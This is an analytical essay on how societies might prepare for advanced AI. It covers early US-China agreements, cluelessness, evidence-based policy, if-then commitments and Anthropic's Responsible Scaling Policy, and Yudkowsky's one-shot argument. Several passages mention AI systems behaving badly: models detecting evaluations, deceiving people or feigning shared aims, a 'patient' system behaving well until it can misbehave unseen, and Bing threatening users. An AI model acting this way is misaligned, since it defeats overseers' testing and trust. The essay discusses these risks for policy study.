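MacAskill and Moorhouse's most distinctive reason for acting early is that some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will end up with power. The United States and China could promise now that whichever reaches superintelligence first will respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits. Both countries should want this, they argue, because a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of all of it.

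If only the amount of resources matters, the guarantee and the gamble are equal. With the total set to 1, the guarantee gives 0.2, and the gamble gives an expected 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2. The guarantee is better only if each extra unit of resources is worth less to its owner than the one before. A simple way to represent this is to value a share x at its square root, v(x) = √x. The guarantee is then worth √0.2, or about 0.45, while the gamble is still worth 0.2. A country with these values would prefer to race only if its chance of winning were above about 45 per cent.

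Most people seem to be more cautious than that. Economists measure this caution with an index of relative risk aversion, which is 0 for someone who values resources in proportion to their amount and 0.5 for the square-root rule. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that the index is usually above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. Under the standard formula, an index of 1 or above makes ending up with nothing infinitely bad, so a person with that index would refuse the gamble unless victory were certain. This result shouldn't be taken literally, but it also suggests that most people would be reluctant to take the gamble.

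The square-root rule also shows why the promise has to come early. Suppose one country has an 80 per cent chance of winning, and the two agree to divide everything 80 to 20:

| Country | Value of its guaranteed share | Value of racing |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog (20% chance of winning) | √0.2 ≈ 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Favourite (80% chance of winning) | √0.8 ≈ 0.89 | 0.80 |

Both sides do better by agreeing to share, though the favourite gains much less. Once the favourite thinks its chance of winning is above 89 per cent, it does better by racing, and after it has won, it has no selfish reason to share.

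The calculation assumes that leaders care about how much they have, rather than mainly about having more than a rival. A government that wants to dominate would get little satisfaction from a fifth of everything. A movement that wanted to spread its way of life to as many stars as possible might value each additional share as much as the last, in which case the guarantee would lose its advantage. The figure of 1.4 describes attitudes to money, and these may be a poor guide to how states treat power. On the other hand, the total may not be fixed. If racing makes a catastrophe more likely, a modest share of the abundance from a safe transition could be larger than what a country should expect to gain by racing.

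Each side must also trust the other to keep its word if it wins. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this very challenging and hope that AI can help, perhaps by verifying that each country's automated forces obey the treaty. So the agreement may need technology that does not yet exist when both sides are willing to sign because neither knows who will win.

### Better decisions and targeted measures

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect surprises, so they favour measures that improve decisions on many subjects, along with targeted measures that look good across many possible futures. The general measures would help build what this report calls adaptive capacity, but the targeted ones require a kind of foresight that advocates of general capacity doubt anyone has.

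One general measure is to build AI tools for reasoning and coordination. Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026) describes a tool that would let anyone type in a question about the future and get a probability as accurate as the best human forecasters'. Another would add context to misleading posts anywhere online, choosing notes that a large proportion of readers find helpful. In negotiations, each side could tell a neutral AI system what it would really accept, and the system would look for a deal without revealing either side's secrets. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI delegates could forget everything except the agreed terms.

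There is a little evidence that such tools can improve reasoning. In one experiment that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, brief conversations with OpenAI's GPT-4 reduced people's confidence in various conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and the effect lasted a couple of months. That is encouraging for fact-checking, but advising a government on an unprecedented problem is much harder than correcting a false belief. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, recommends the field to some readers but describes it as not yet mature.

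Another general measure is to make sure that public servants can use AI. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025, British and American officials working on sensitive matters could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments could revise those rules, sign confidentiality agreements with developers and start training staff before a crisis in which they urgently need AI advice.

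One targeted measure would be a treaty requiring broad international consent before anyone sends a mission beyond the Solar System. Countries would give up little by agreeing to it now, when almost nobody is thinking about such missions, and it would give people time to consult superintelligent advisers before anyone had claimed other stars. Rules on resources within the Solar System could be written to take effect only once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose a similar trigger for recognising that an intelligence explosion has begun. Advocates of waiting for evidence have developed this idea much further.

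MacAskill and Moorhouse also want minimum standards for digital minds. A law could require that any sentient digital mind be able to express its interests accurately and say that it wants to leave its situation. Lawmakers could pass it without agreeing on which systems are conscious, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think such agreement is unlikely.

### Objections from people who expect an intelligence explosion

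One favourable review, *The next decades will plausibly be completely insane*, calls the paper's main thesis probably right, though its author hopes to be hired by Forethought. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, was far more critical in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum (2025). Colbourn objected that MacAskill and Moorhouse assume people can align superintelligence, which nobody has shown to be possible even in principle. If people cannot align it, Colbourn argued, AI will take over and most of the other challenges will never arise. Colbourn therefore wanted a global moratorium and complained that the paper never mentions one.

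Moorhouse replied that a risk that would ruin everything else does not automatically deserve all the effort. A car crash on the way to a wedding would undo all the preparations, but couples don't spend the whole wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn answered that crashes are unlikely, and that a better comparison would be one of the couple joining a mission to Mars before the wedding, when half the engineers on the guest list thought the mission was a death trap.

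Moorhouse also tried to show that the disagreement matters less than it seems. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of AI takeover at 60 per cent and an optimist puts it at 1 per cent. Other things being equal, the pessimist should value work on preventing takeover 60 times as highly as the optimist does. Work on the other challenges is useful only if no takeover happens, which the pessimist thinks is 40 per cent likely and the optimist 99 per cent. The pessimist should therefore value that work about 0.4 times as highly (40 ÷ 99), a much smaller gap. With Colbourn's own estimate of about 90 per cent, the figure falls to 0.1.

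Colbourn thought even that was too generous, because work on living with superintelligence is redundant if the only way to avoid takeover is never to build it. This is true of rules for settling distant stars, but less true of confidential monitoring tools, which countries would need to enforce a moratorium.

Colbourn had a stronger objection to the proposal to start the intelligence explosion sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that an earlier start might spread the change over more years and make its fastest period easier to manage. Colbourn called this reckless because nobody knows at what point AI would begin to improve itself rapidly. Moorhouse agreed that it would be reckless if it made runaway software improvement happen sooner or more likely to happen, and conceded that perhaps the paper should have stressed the option of pausing. MacAskill has since written, in a comment on *A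 reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that the option to slow AI down would be extremely valuable.

Kapoor and Narayanan would dispute an earlier step in this argument, because they expect AI's effects to arrive only as fast as organisations change. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply to people who doubt an intelligence explosion that much of the preparation would do little harm if it proved unnecessary, and that it is too late to buy home insurance once smoke is coming under the kitchen door. Their reply works well for training civil servants but less well for treaties, because a precedent that lasts 60 years is valuable only if it is a good one, and negotiators would be writing it before they understood the problem. Temporary rules and rules with triggers reduce that danger but give up some of the permanence that made early action attractive.

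### Whether anyone can tell what is robustly good

Targeted measures are supposed to look good across many possible futures, but nobody can describe most of those futures. Philosophers call the resulting difficulty *cluelessness*. In its strongest form, cluelessness means having no idea whether an action will make the world better or worse, counting all its consequences, including those in the distant future.

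*Cluelessness* (DiGiovanni, 2026) argues from three premises that concern for everyone's good, taken alone, never justifies choosing one action over another. The first is that to prefer an action for the good of everyone, a person needs grounds for expecting that an ideal reasoner, able to add up all the consequences, would give it the higher expected value. The second is that a person whose understanding of the consequences is too coarse has no such grounds. The third is that people's understanding is that coarse for every pair of actions, because they have never thought of some important possibilities and can picture others only vaguely.

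A rule requiring broad consent for missions beyond the Solar System might prevent one country from claiming the galaxy. It might also hold back the countries that obey it while a less scrupulous one launches in secret, or preserve any moral errors the consenting governments share for billions of years. To say that the rule is good on balance, someone would have to weigh these outcomes and others nobody has thought of. This resembles Paul's difficulty with parenthood, except that here most of the outcomes are unknown, as well as their values.

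MacAskill has argued that since nobody knows whether the unknown consequences are good or bad, people should treat them as cancelling out. DiGiovanni replies that not knowing whether they are good or bad overall is different from knowing that they balance. Each new consideration people discover changes what they should expect of the ones still undiscovered, and there is no reason for the good and the bad to stay exactly equal. Hilary Greaves and MacAskill have also argued that unawareness is no worse than ordinary uncertainty, in which people lack information but still make trade-offs. DiGiovanni answers that people who are merely uncertain can at least say precisely what the possible outcomes are.

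The dispute is unsettled. A competition for critiques of the argument drew 76 essays in August 2026, and Aldred and Tremlett (2026), in *Results*, report that the judges' minds had "not been significantly changed", though DiGiovanni was one of the three judges. The winner, Elliott Thornley, argued that even someone who cannot settle on a single set of probabilities can rule some actions out. If an action is not best under any set they consider reasonable, some way of choosing at random among the alternatives does better under every set. Another judge, Jesse Clifton, liked the argument but thought it gave very little support to the remaining actions. Staying at a relatively responsible AI company could be best under one set of probabilities and terrible under another, where the best action is to resign and campaign for a pause.

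DiGiovanni's conclusion about cluelessness applies only to people trying to improve the whole future of the universe, and it leaves other reasons for acting intact. A government that wants to prevent a coup in the next ten years doesn't need to know how the coup would affect distant galaxies. DiGiovanni also accepts that people can judge actions sensibly when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success with similar problems. Forethought similarly argues that people can predict and influence the early effects of AI better than the later ones. So the case for preparing on partial foresight is good for measures that should bring benefits within a few years, and much weaker for rules on settling other stars.

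Even nearer measures can turn out to do harm. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that merging all advanced AI development into one project would reduce the pressure to cut corners on safety, but would also put enormous power in a few hands. Legal rights might give digital minds less reason to deceive people, but might also make it easier for AI systems to take control. Each measure looks good for one challenge on the list but could worsen another. Checking a measure against every challenge on the list is therefore a useful test, though a measure that passes could still worsen a challenge that isn't listed.

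### Better decisions for bad actors

A general measure avoids some of this difficulty because its designers do not have to predict which problem it will help with, but they also cannot predict who will use it. A forecasting tool that helps a finance minister anticipate a banking crisis could also help a general work out which regiments would oppose a coup. MacAskill and Moorhouse list this risk among their own challenges. They call it "super-strategy" and say AI could give every user the skill to turn opponents against each other, exploit loopholes and find material for blackmail.

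MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several partial remedies. Developers can build AI advisers that refuse to help with attempts to seize power, even legal ones. Wide access would keep a small group from having the only good adviser, and voters, investors and employees can try to put responsible people in charge. But if wide access means publishing model weights, users can remove the safeguards that make the advisers refuse. MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that buyers will prefer honest AI systems, but they observe that politicians choose human advisers partly for loyalty and shared ideology, so a politician who wants a flattering AI adviser may be able to buy one.

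*Using AI to enhance societal decision making* (Qureshi, 2025) favours tools that do a lot of public good and carry little strategic risk, partly because work on decision-making tools can also speed up AI research in general. This rule is sensible. A tool's risk depends largely on whether its users want the same thing. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, Kennedy and Khrushchev both wanted to avoid nuclear war, so better information and more time helped them both. When people want incompatible things, better advice helps each of them fight. A system for confidential verification works only if both parties agree to use it, so it is safer to develop early than a strategy tool that one person can use alone.

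## The case for waiting for evidence, with triggers agreed in advance

When a government writes a rule on AI before it understands the problem, it is partly guessing. If it guesses wrong, companies waste money complying with the rule, officials waste years enforcing it, and anyone who profits from it will resist its repeal. If the danger never appears, the public may be slower to believe the next warning. A person can therefore be seriously worried about AI and still want governments to hold off on costly rules until the evidence is better.

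### Too early or too late

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In 1910, planners could have designed suburbs around trams quite easily, but few of them knew what cars would do to cities. By 1970 planners knew, but millions of people already lived in places where they could not buy groceries without a car.

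With AI, this problem is a choice between entrenching poor measures and acting too late. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), which more than 100 experts helped to prepare, calls it the *evidence dilemma*. The dilemma is severe because AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks comes slowly.

Both dilemmas give as much reason to act early as to wait, so advocates of waiting also have to argue that mistaken rules are a worse danger than late ones, at least for now. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024) argue this about what they call "highly committal policy". They think major laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks may do more harm than good, so the evidence for such laws should meet a high standard. One of their examples is American and European rules that have used thresholds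 of training computing power to decide which models to cover. Bommasani and colleagues saw no solid evidence for the particular thresholds governments had chosen.

They still want governments to act in the meantime. They recommend research on *marginal risk*, the danger an AI model adds to what people can already do with tools such as search engines. They also want more openness from developers and an early warning system. Finally, they propose a blueprint for how to respond if certain conditions arise, such as a particular capability or a proven harm. People who disagree about whether AI will make large cyberattacks more likely could still agree on what to do if it does.

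Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes the company following a strategy of this kind in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026). In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic believed that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. But Amodei writes that nobody knew what form these risks would take or how best to test for them, and that a law written then could easily have created pointless paperwork and missed the main dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that made developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and left stricter rules for later.

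By June 2026 Amodei thought the evidence had arrived, mainly because an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, had shown that AI could threaten the computer systems of banks and other critical infrastructure. He now wants outside experts to test the most powerful models for four dangers and governments to be able to block a model that fails. He also worries that governments' first steps are at least a year behind the technology. Anthropic had a commercial interest in light rules during the years of waiting, so its account is weak evidence that waiting was right, but it does show that waiting can leave governments behind the technology even when the evidence arrives.

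### Evidence that nobody has to produce

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the largest models. He said regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Transformer, a publication on AI policy, reported that many who had begun calling for evidence-based policy were critics of the bill who doubted AI could cause a catastrophe.

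*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) replies that demanding too much proof can delay necessary action and make the proof harder to get. Much of the evidence belongs to the companies that governments would regulate. Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users when it was released in February 2023, and Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Companies may also avoid creating evidence, because lawyers commonly warn them that an engineer's email about a dangerous design could help the other side in court.

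Existing evidence can be misleading. Harms that are easy to measure get more study than subtle ones, and a clean record can hide a danger. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and those successes made it easier to neglect safety warnings. Industries have also exploited honest scientific doubt. In 1965 a cancer doctor told the US Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence", and opponents of climate policy made the same demand decades later. Casper and colleagues add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* did not list the company ties of five of its seventeen authors. Readers should have been told about those ties, but the ties don't make the argument wrong.

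Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from *process* regulation, which governs how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a rule requiring nutrition labels is about process. Ignorance can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner. If a government made developers register every model above a certain size and chose the wrong size, some companies would fill in unnecessary forms, which is a small burden compared with the benefit of knowing who is building what.

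They list fifteen measures of the second kind, including independent risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025, Britain and the United States had each fully adopted only one, a government institute to study AI. Some American states have since made incident reports mandatory.

The disagreement here is smaller than the titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues also want developers to disclose more, and Bommasani later told Stanford HAI, in *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy*, that policy should speed up the production of evidence so that a lack of it does not paralyse governments. The remaining dispute is about expensive measures against harms that might come suddenly. Better reporting may not help enough with those harms, because sceptics might not be convinced until a disaster had happened.

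### Governments that act only after a crisis

Even good evidence may not move governments. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) argue that people have foreseen the problems well enough, but politics prevents agreement. The United States does not want to constrain its AI industry, China will not let outsiders inspect its models, and most other countries fear losing access to the technology. They think rapid progress on global rules may become possible only when an AI crisis makes doing nothing too damaging, and they want governments to have plans ready for one.

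Wilkinson and colleagues propose "off-the-shelf" agreements for AI, modeled on a treaty amendment on hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. American officials had led the drafting of a plan to phase out these gases years before other countries would accept it. When the politics changed, negotiators could start from the existing text, and they agreed the Kigali Amendment in 2016. For AI, governments would settle the scope and main obligations before a crisis, leave some parts adjustable to suit it, and rely on existing institutions for enforcement. Each government would also decide in advance which events would activate its emergency powers, and legislatures would hold it to account for using them.

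Only some past crises led to better rules. The 2008 financial crisis did, because it hurt every major economy at once, economists understood how the trouble was spreading, and central banks already had the authority to act. Poorer countries had little say in the new rules but had to live with them.

In May 2017 a malicious program called WannaCry locked the files of more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It cost Britain's National Health Service 92 million pounds. Britain reorganised its response to cyberattacks, but little changed internationally because no institution had the job of coordinating countries. COVID-19 was far worse and still produced few lasting international arrangements. Wilkinson and colleagues blame this on weak institutions, distrust of experts and arguments over who was at fault.

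An AI crisis could easily resemble the pandemic in these ways. If an AI trading system caused a crash that hurt Europe more than China, governments might spend months arguing about whether AI was responsible. Wilkinson and colleagues also list losing control of an AI system among the crises that could lead to cooperation, but people could learn from such a crisis only if they regained control.

Drafting in advance also takes more understanding than the HFC example suggests. The HFC drafters knew which gases they wanted to phase out. Someone drafting an emergency treaty on AI has to guess what the emergency will be, and the treaty's adjustable parts can cover only some of the possibilities.

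### What an if-then commitment contains

An *if-then commitment* is a promise made now to take a stated measure if a stated sign of danger appears. It is meant to trigger action before people are hurt, whereas a crisis does so only afterward. In the general form given by Karnofsky (2024), if an AI model has capability X, the developer must have safeguards Y in place and will delay releasing the model if necessary. Bank regulators already use something similar. They score the world's largest banks on how much damage their failure would do, and a bank that scores above a threshold automatically faces closer supervision and must hold more capital.

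Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea for AI in 2023, explains it through a detailed example in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). It has four parts:

1. **A tripwire.** This is the capability that activates the promise. In the example, an AI model can advise a would-be terrorist so well that the person has a substantial chance, perhaps more than 10 per cent, of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The person has a college education, about 50,000 dollars and six months, but no relevant expertise.
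2. **Tests.** These show whether a model is near the tripwire.
3. **Safeguards.** The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal them.
4. **A pause.** If the developer can't provide the safeguards, it must not release the model or even keep it. In practice it would have to stop development when warning signs appeared.

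The tests are the hardest part. The ideal experiment would be to give novices an AI model and see whether they could build the weapon, but nobody can allow that. Researchers could ask volunteers to do harmless laboratory work of similar difficulty, with and without the model's help, but such studies are slow and costly. Most tests just ask the model questions about chemistry or biology. Answering questions is easier than guiding a novice through months of work, so a model that does badly is probably far from the tripwire, but one that does well could be close to it or still a long way off.

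The arrangement is very attractive because people can accept it without agreeing about the future. Someone who expects dangerous models next year expects the safeguards to start then, while someone who thinks such models will never exist expects to pay only for some tests. MacAskill and Moorhouse's proposed rules for the Solar System have the same advantage, since they would apply only once the space economy reached a certain size.

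Karnofsky thought if-then commitments were a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, and could miss the most important dangers if nobody had thought of them. But some safeguards need little foresight. For example, protecting a model's weights from theft is useful whatever the model turns out to be capable of. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky also warned that voluntary promises would not stop companies from racing towards large profits, and that governments would eventually have to enforce such promises.

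### How the promises fared

Anthropic published the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. The policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards that each would require. In May 2025 Anthropic activated the third level, which mainly covers models that could help people with modest skills make chemical or biological weapons. It began running classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content and block it.

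Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on the policy, believes the company would not have become so good at blocking this content without it. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and the policy gave them a common goal. Karnofsky is not neutral, but his explanation is believable because most organisations find it easier to meet a published requirement than a vague aspiration.

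The tripwire worked less well. Anthropic (2026) found that its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. Anthropic was able to introduce the safeguards as a precaution. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but the evidence was too unclear for that.

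The next levels would have been much more demanding, because they implied protecting model weights from hostile states' hackers. The research organisation RAND describes the strongest version of that protection as "currently not possible". Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, saw no way to meet such a standard in time except by pausing development, potentially for years, or doing something nearly as drastic. Karnofsky expected a long period in which Anthropic could neither show that its models were safe nor convince others that they were dangerous. If Anthropic stopped alone during that period, most people might think it was raising a false alarm.

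In February 2026 Anthropic removed the implied promise to pause. Its new policy separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds regular risk reports and a list of nonbinding public goals. Anthropic has continued to revise the policy, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.

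In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund point out that the original promise was weaker than many people believed, because a footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors did not match them. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because the consequences of admitting it would be so serious. Williams and Freund think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but on balance they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not have kept. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports that many outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider all such pledges from AI companies worthless.

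Agreeing on a warning sign beforehand achieves much less if people can always reinterpret it after it appears. The post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines that a cautious person in 2020 would have committed to a pause if AI appeared to deceive people or pretended to share its developers' aims. AI models have since done these things or come close, and the post concludes that developers should pause now. A less worried reader could conclude that people in 2020 would have chosen bad triggers, because a laboratory example of deception turned out to be less dangerous than it sounded. I don't think the post settles which conclusion is right.

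So the promises worked when one company could manage the safeguards, but failed when keeping them might have meant falling behind. Another problem was that Anthropic itself judged whether its tripwires had been crossed. A bank, by contrast, does not calculate its own score and then decide whether to hold more capital. Outside testing of the kind Amodei now proposes would remove that conflict of interest, but it would not make ambiguous results clearer.

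### When a trigger is the best choice

An invented example shows how much depends on the trigger's reliability. Suppose AI's effects will be either mild or severe, and a government can act early, wait, or prepare a measure that takes effect when a warning sign appears. If it acts early, it loses 5 units in either case and another 40 if the effects are severe. If it waits, it loses nothing in the mild case and 100 units in the severe one. If it uses the trigger, it loses 2 units to testing and preparation, and its total loss in the severe case is 57 because it acts later.

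If the severe world has probability p, weighting each loss by its probability gives these expected losses:

| Policy | Loss if mild | Loss if severe | Expected loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act early | 5 | 45 | 5 + 40p | 5 |
| Wait | 0 | 100 | 100p | 55 |
| Trigger that always fires | 2 | 57 | 2 + 55p | 12 |
| Trigger that fails one time in three | 2 | 72 | 2 + 70p | 27 |

A trigger that always fires does better than waiting when p is above about 4 per cent (2 + 55p < 100p), and better than acting early when p is below 20 per cent (2 + 55p < 5 + 40p). Between those figures it is the best of the three options. The government should wait if the danger is less likely than that, and act early if it is more likely.

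Suppose the trigger fails to fire in one severe world out of three, perhaps because the tests miss the danger. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, which makes such failures more likely. The government then loses the full 100 as well as the 2 it spent on preparation, so the average loss in the severe world is ⅔ × 57 + ⅓ × 102, or 72. The trigger is now the best choice only if p is between about 7 and 10 per cent. If it failed to fire about half the time, it would never be the best choice.

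A government that does not know p could compare regret instead. Regret is the difference between the loss it suffers and the smallest loss possible in the same world. If it waits and the world is severe, it loses 100 when it could have lost 45, so its regret is 55. Acting early has the smallest maximum regret, only 5, whether or not the trigger is reliable. This favours early action only because I assumed that early action has little downside and is fairly effective. A government that expected its early rules to be useless would replace the 45 with a larger number.

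The best choice depends heavily on the assumed losses. If the loss from waiting in the severe world were 1,000 instead of 100, and the unreliable trigger's failures became correspondingly worse, that trigger would be the best choice only when p was between about 0.3 and 0.9 per cent. People who disagree about whether AI could end civilisation are disagreeing about how large such losses could be. The table also assumes that the trigger never fires by mistake in the mild world, but Anthropic's experience with biology tests suggests that a developer may have to impose safeguards without ever learning whether they were necessary.

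Above all, the table assumes that someone can list the possible worlds and estimate the harm in each. Under deep uncertainty, people cannot agree on either. The table has no column for a danger that nobody has thought of, and nobody can design a test for one. A government that relied on triggers alone would be about as unprepared for such a danger as one that had simply waited, unless some of its safeguards, such as secure storage of model weights, happened to help.

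## The case that readiness requires understanding

A trigger is useful only if people notice it and still have time to act. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubt that either condition will hold for AI. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. Cities learned to run fire brigades by surviving fires, and hospitals bought generators after blackouts, but nobody can learn this way from a failure that kills everyone. If AI could fail like that, people would have to know what a system was going to do before they switched it on.

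### Thresholds that nobody can see

In *Can we adopt a wait-and-see approach?*, part of the book's online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares answer no, because nobody knows where the critical thresholds are. A chimpanzee's brain is about a quarter the size of a human's and has much the same structure. Someone comparing only the brains would have struggled to tell that one species would walk on the moon. AI might cross a similar threshold when it can automate all AI research. That could happen quietly inside a company, with no smaller disaster first to alert anyone. Developers can't rule it out, because they can't predict exactly what a new model will be able to do until they run it.

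The comparison shows that a threshold can be hard to see, but not that AI has one, and Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know whether it does. An observer who missed the human threshold would still have had hundreds of thousands of years to notice the consequences before humans reached the moon, and AI might leave much less time.

Yudkowsky argued earlier, in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, that people would dispute any warning sign. He cites the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90 per cent confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction and three years later oversaw the first one. He also describes a 1968 experiment in which smoke filled a room where students were answering a questionnaire. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but five out of eight groups of three did nothing. Yudkowsky thinks they were afraid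 of looking foolish, and that a fire alarm works mainly by making it respectable to leave. His argument is a good reason to agree on triggers beforehand, though Anthropic's ambiguous biology tests suggest that a clear alarm for AI is hard to build.

### Only one attempt

Even a warning that everyone accepted would help little if the first response failed and nobody could try again. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky argues that humanity gets only one attempt at the problem of superintelligence as a whole. People may recover from many small mistakes along the way, but a bad enough failure would end their chance to try again.

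One of his examples is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had expected that something might go wrong, without knowing what, and had built it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could no longer receive a correction.

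This is a serious objection to relying on general capacity. Radio updates are the sort of tool Wildavsky might have recommended, because they can fix faults nobody has predicted, but they can't fix a fault in the radio link. Governments have the same weakness, since they can correct their mistakes only while the institutions that correct them still work. The engineers were still right to include the radio, because without it they could have done nothing about the battery.

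Yudkowsky's next example is the Mars Observer probe, which NASA launched in 1992 and lost contact with three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours leaked past a valve, built up in the fuel lines over eleven months of weightlessness, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the relevant physics, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on the ground reproduced those eleven months. A project that nobody understands has much worse prospects than this one had. But the loss also suggests that a society could wait until it understood AI and still fail.

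France in 1940 is the example closest to how governments usually prepare. From 1929 the French built the Maginot Line, a chain of forts with stockpiles of food and ammunition and underground railways to supply them. French commanders thought an army would need at least three days, and probably a week, to get through the Ardennes forest, which would give them time to move troops there. The Germans got through faster, and France fell. France had tools, plans and reserves, but they suited the previous war. It later recovered because its allies were still fighting, whereas humanity as a whole would have no allies to rescue it.

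Yudkowsky disputes the usual reply that developers can practise on weaker AI. He argues that people can survive experiments only on systems that are unable to kill them, and that a system that reasons well will know whether it is able to. He compares practising on weaker AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether to trust them with a billion.

A small invented calculation shows the problem. Suppose a new system has a 50 per cent chance of being trustworthy. It has a 25 per cent chance of being careless, meaning that it misbehaves in one test out of ten, and a 25 per cent chance of being patient, meaning that it behaves well until it can get away with misbehaving. If it passes *n* tests in a row, the probability that it is trustworthy is

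P = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.9ⁿ)

The chance that the system is trustworthy is about 60 per cent after it passes ten tests and about 67 per cent after fifty. More tests don't raise it further, because patient systems pass all of them. To do better, the developer has to find some other difference between trustworthy and patient systems, perhaps by working out how the system reaches its decisions. The calculation assumes that a patient system never slips, which may be too pessimistic.

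### Extinction and the limits of resilience

David Krueger, an AI safety researcher at the University of Montreal who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, applies the argument to resilience. When the organisers of a 2026 study asked experts how societies could stay resilient as AI advances, Krueger (2026) replied that the question assumed humans would still exist, and that other efforts at resilience "are meaningless if humanity goes extinct". Krueger expected that in about five years AI would surpass people in every area, and thought extinction could be more likely than not.

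That is true, but those efforts still have some value now. As Moorhouse's arithmetic showed, even a pessimist should give some weight to work that is useful only if people survive. Some kinds of resilience may also make extinction less likely. Krueger warns that people could lose power to AI gradually as well as suddenly, and institutions that keep people able to make decisions without AI would defend against that.

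*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, focuses on how people should act when they are unsure whether a danger is real. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk *speculative* if research might show that the true risk is zero. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave an asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurements settled the question. Narayanan and Kapoor consider catastrophic misalignment speculative, but not nuclear war, because further observation is unlikely to settle whether a war will happen.

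The AI Futures Project thinks this distinction makes no sense. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at 16 per cent or less, and another quarter put it at 40 per cent or more. Learning whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, for example, could change those estimates, just as learning new facts about AI could change forecasts about AI.

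The AI Futures Project also argues that setting speculative risks aside would be dangerous even if it made sense to classify risks that way. In early March 2020, some people extrapolated the spread of COVID-19 and expected a pandemic, while others thought that forecast relied on too many unproven assumptions. The Project acknowledges that other alarms were false, such as the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet. It asks only that people who are very uncertain not act as if they were sure they were safe.

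This is a good rule, but Narayanan and Kapoor break it less than the reply suggests. The AI Futures Project admits that Narayanan and Kapoor never explicitly told policymakers to ignore speculative risks, and they favour some measures because those would help even if their own view of AI is wrong. Both sides support whistleblower protection, incident reports and more openness from developers. They disagree mainly about measures that would protect against a speculative risk but make something else worse, as limits on development might.

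Last, the AI Futures Project disputes Narayanan and Kapoor's view that there is no need to plan beyond the world they describe. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that people at the start of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity would have been futile. The Project guesses that this comparison puts the next great change 50 to 100 years away, but itself expects the change much sooner. It argues that people should start planning now even if the change were that far off, because many people today wish that earlier generations had built more houses and nuclear power stations, borrowed less and prescribed fewer antibiotics.

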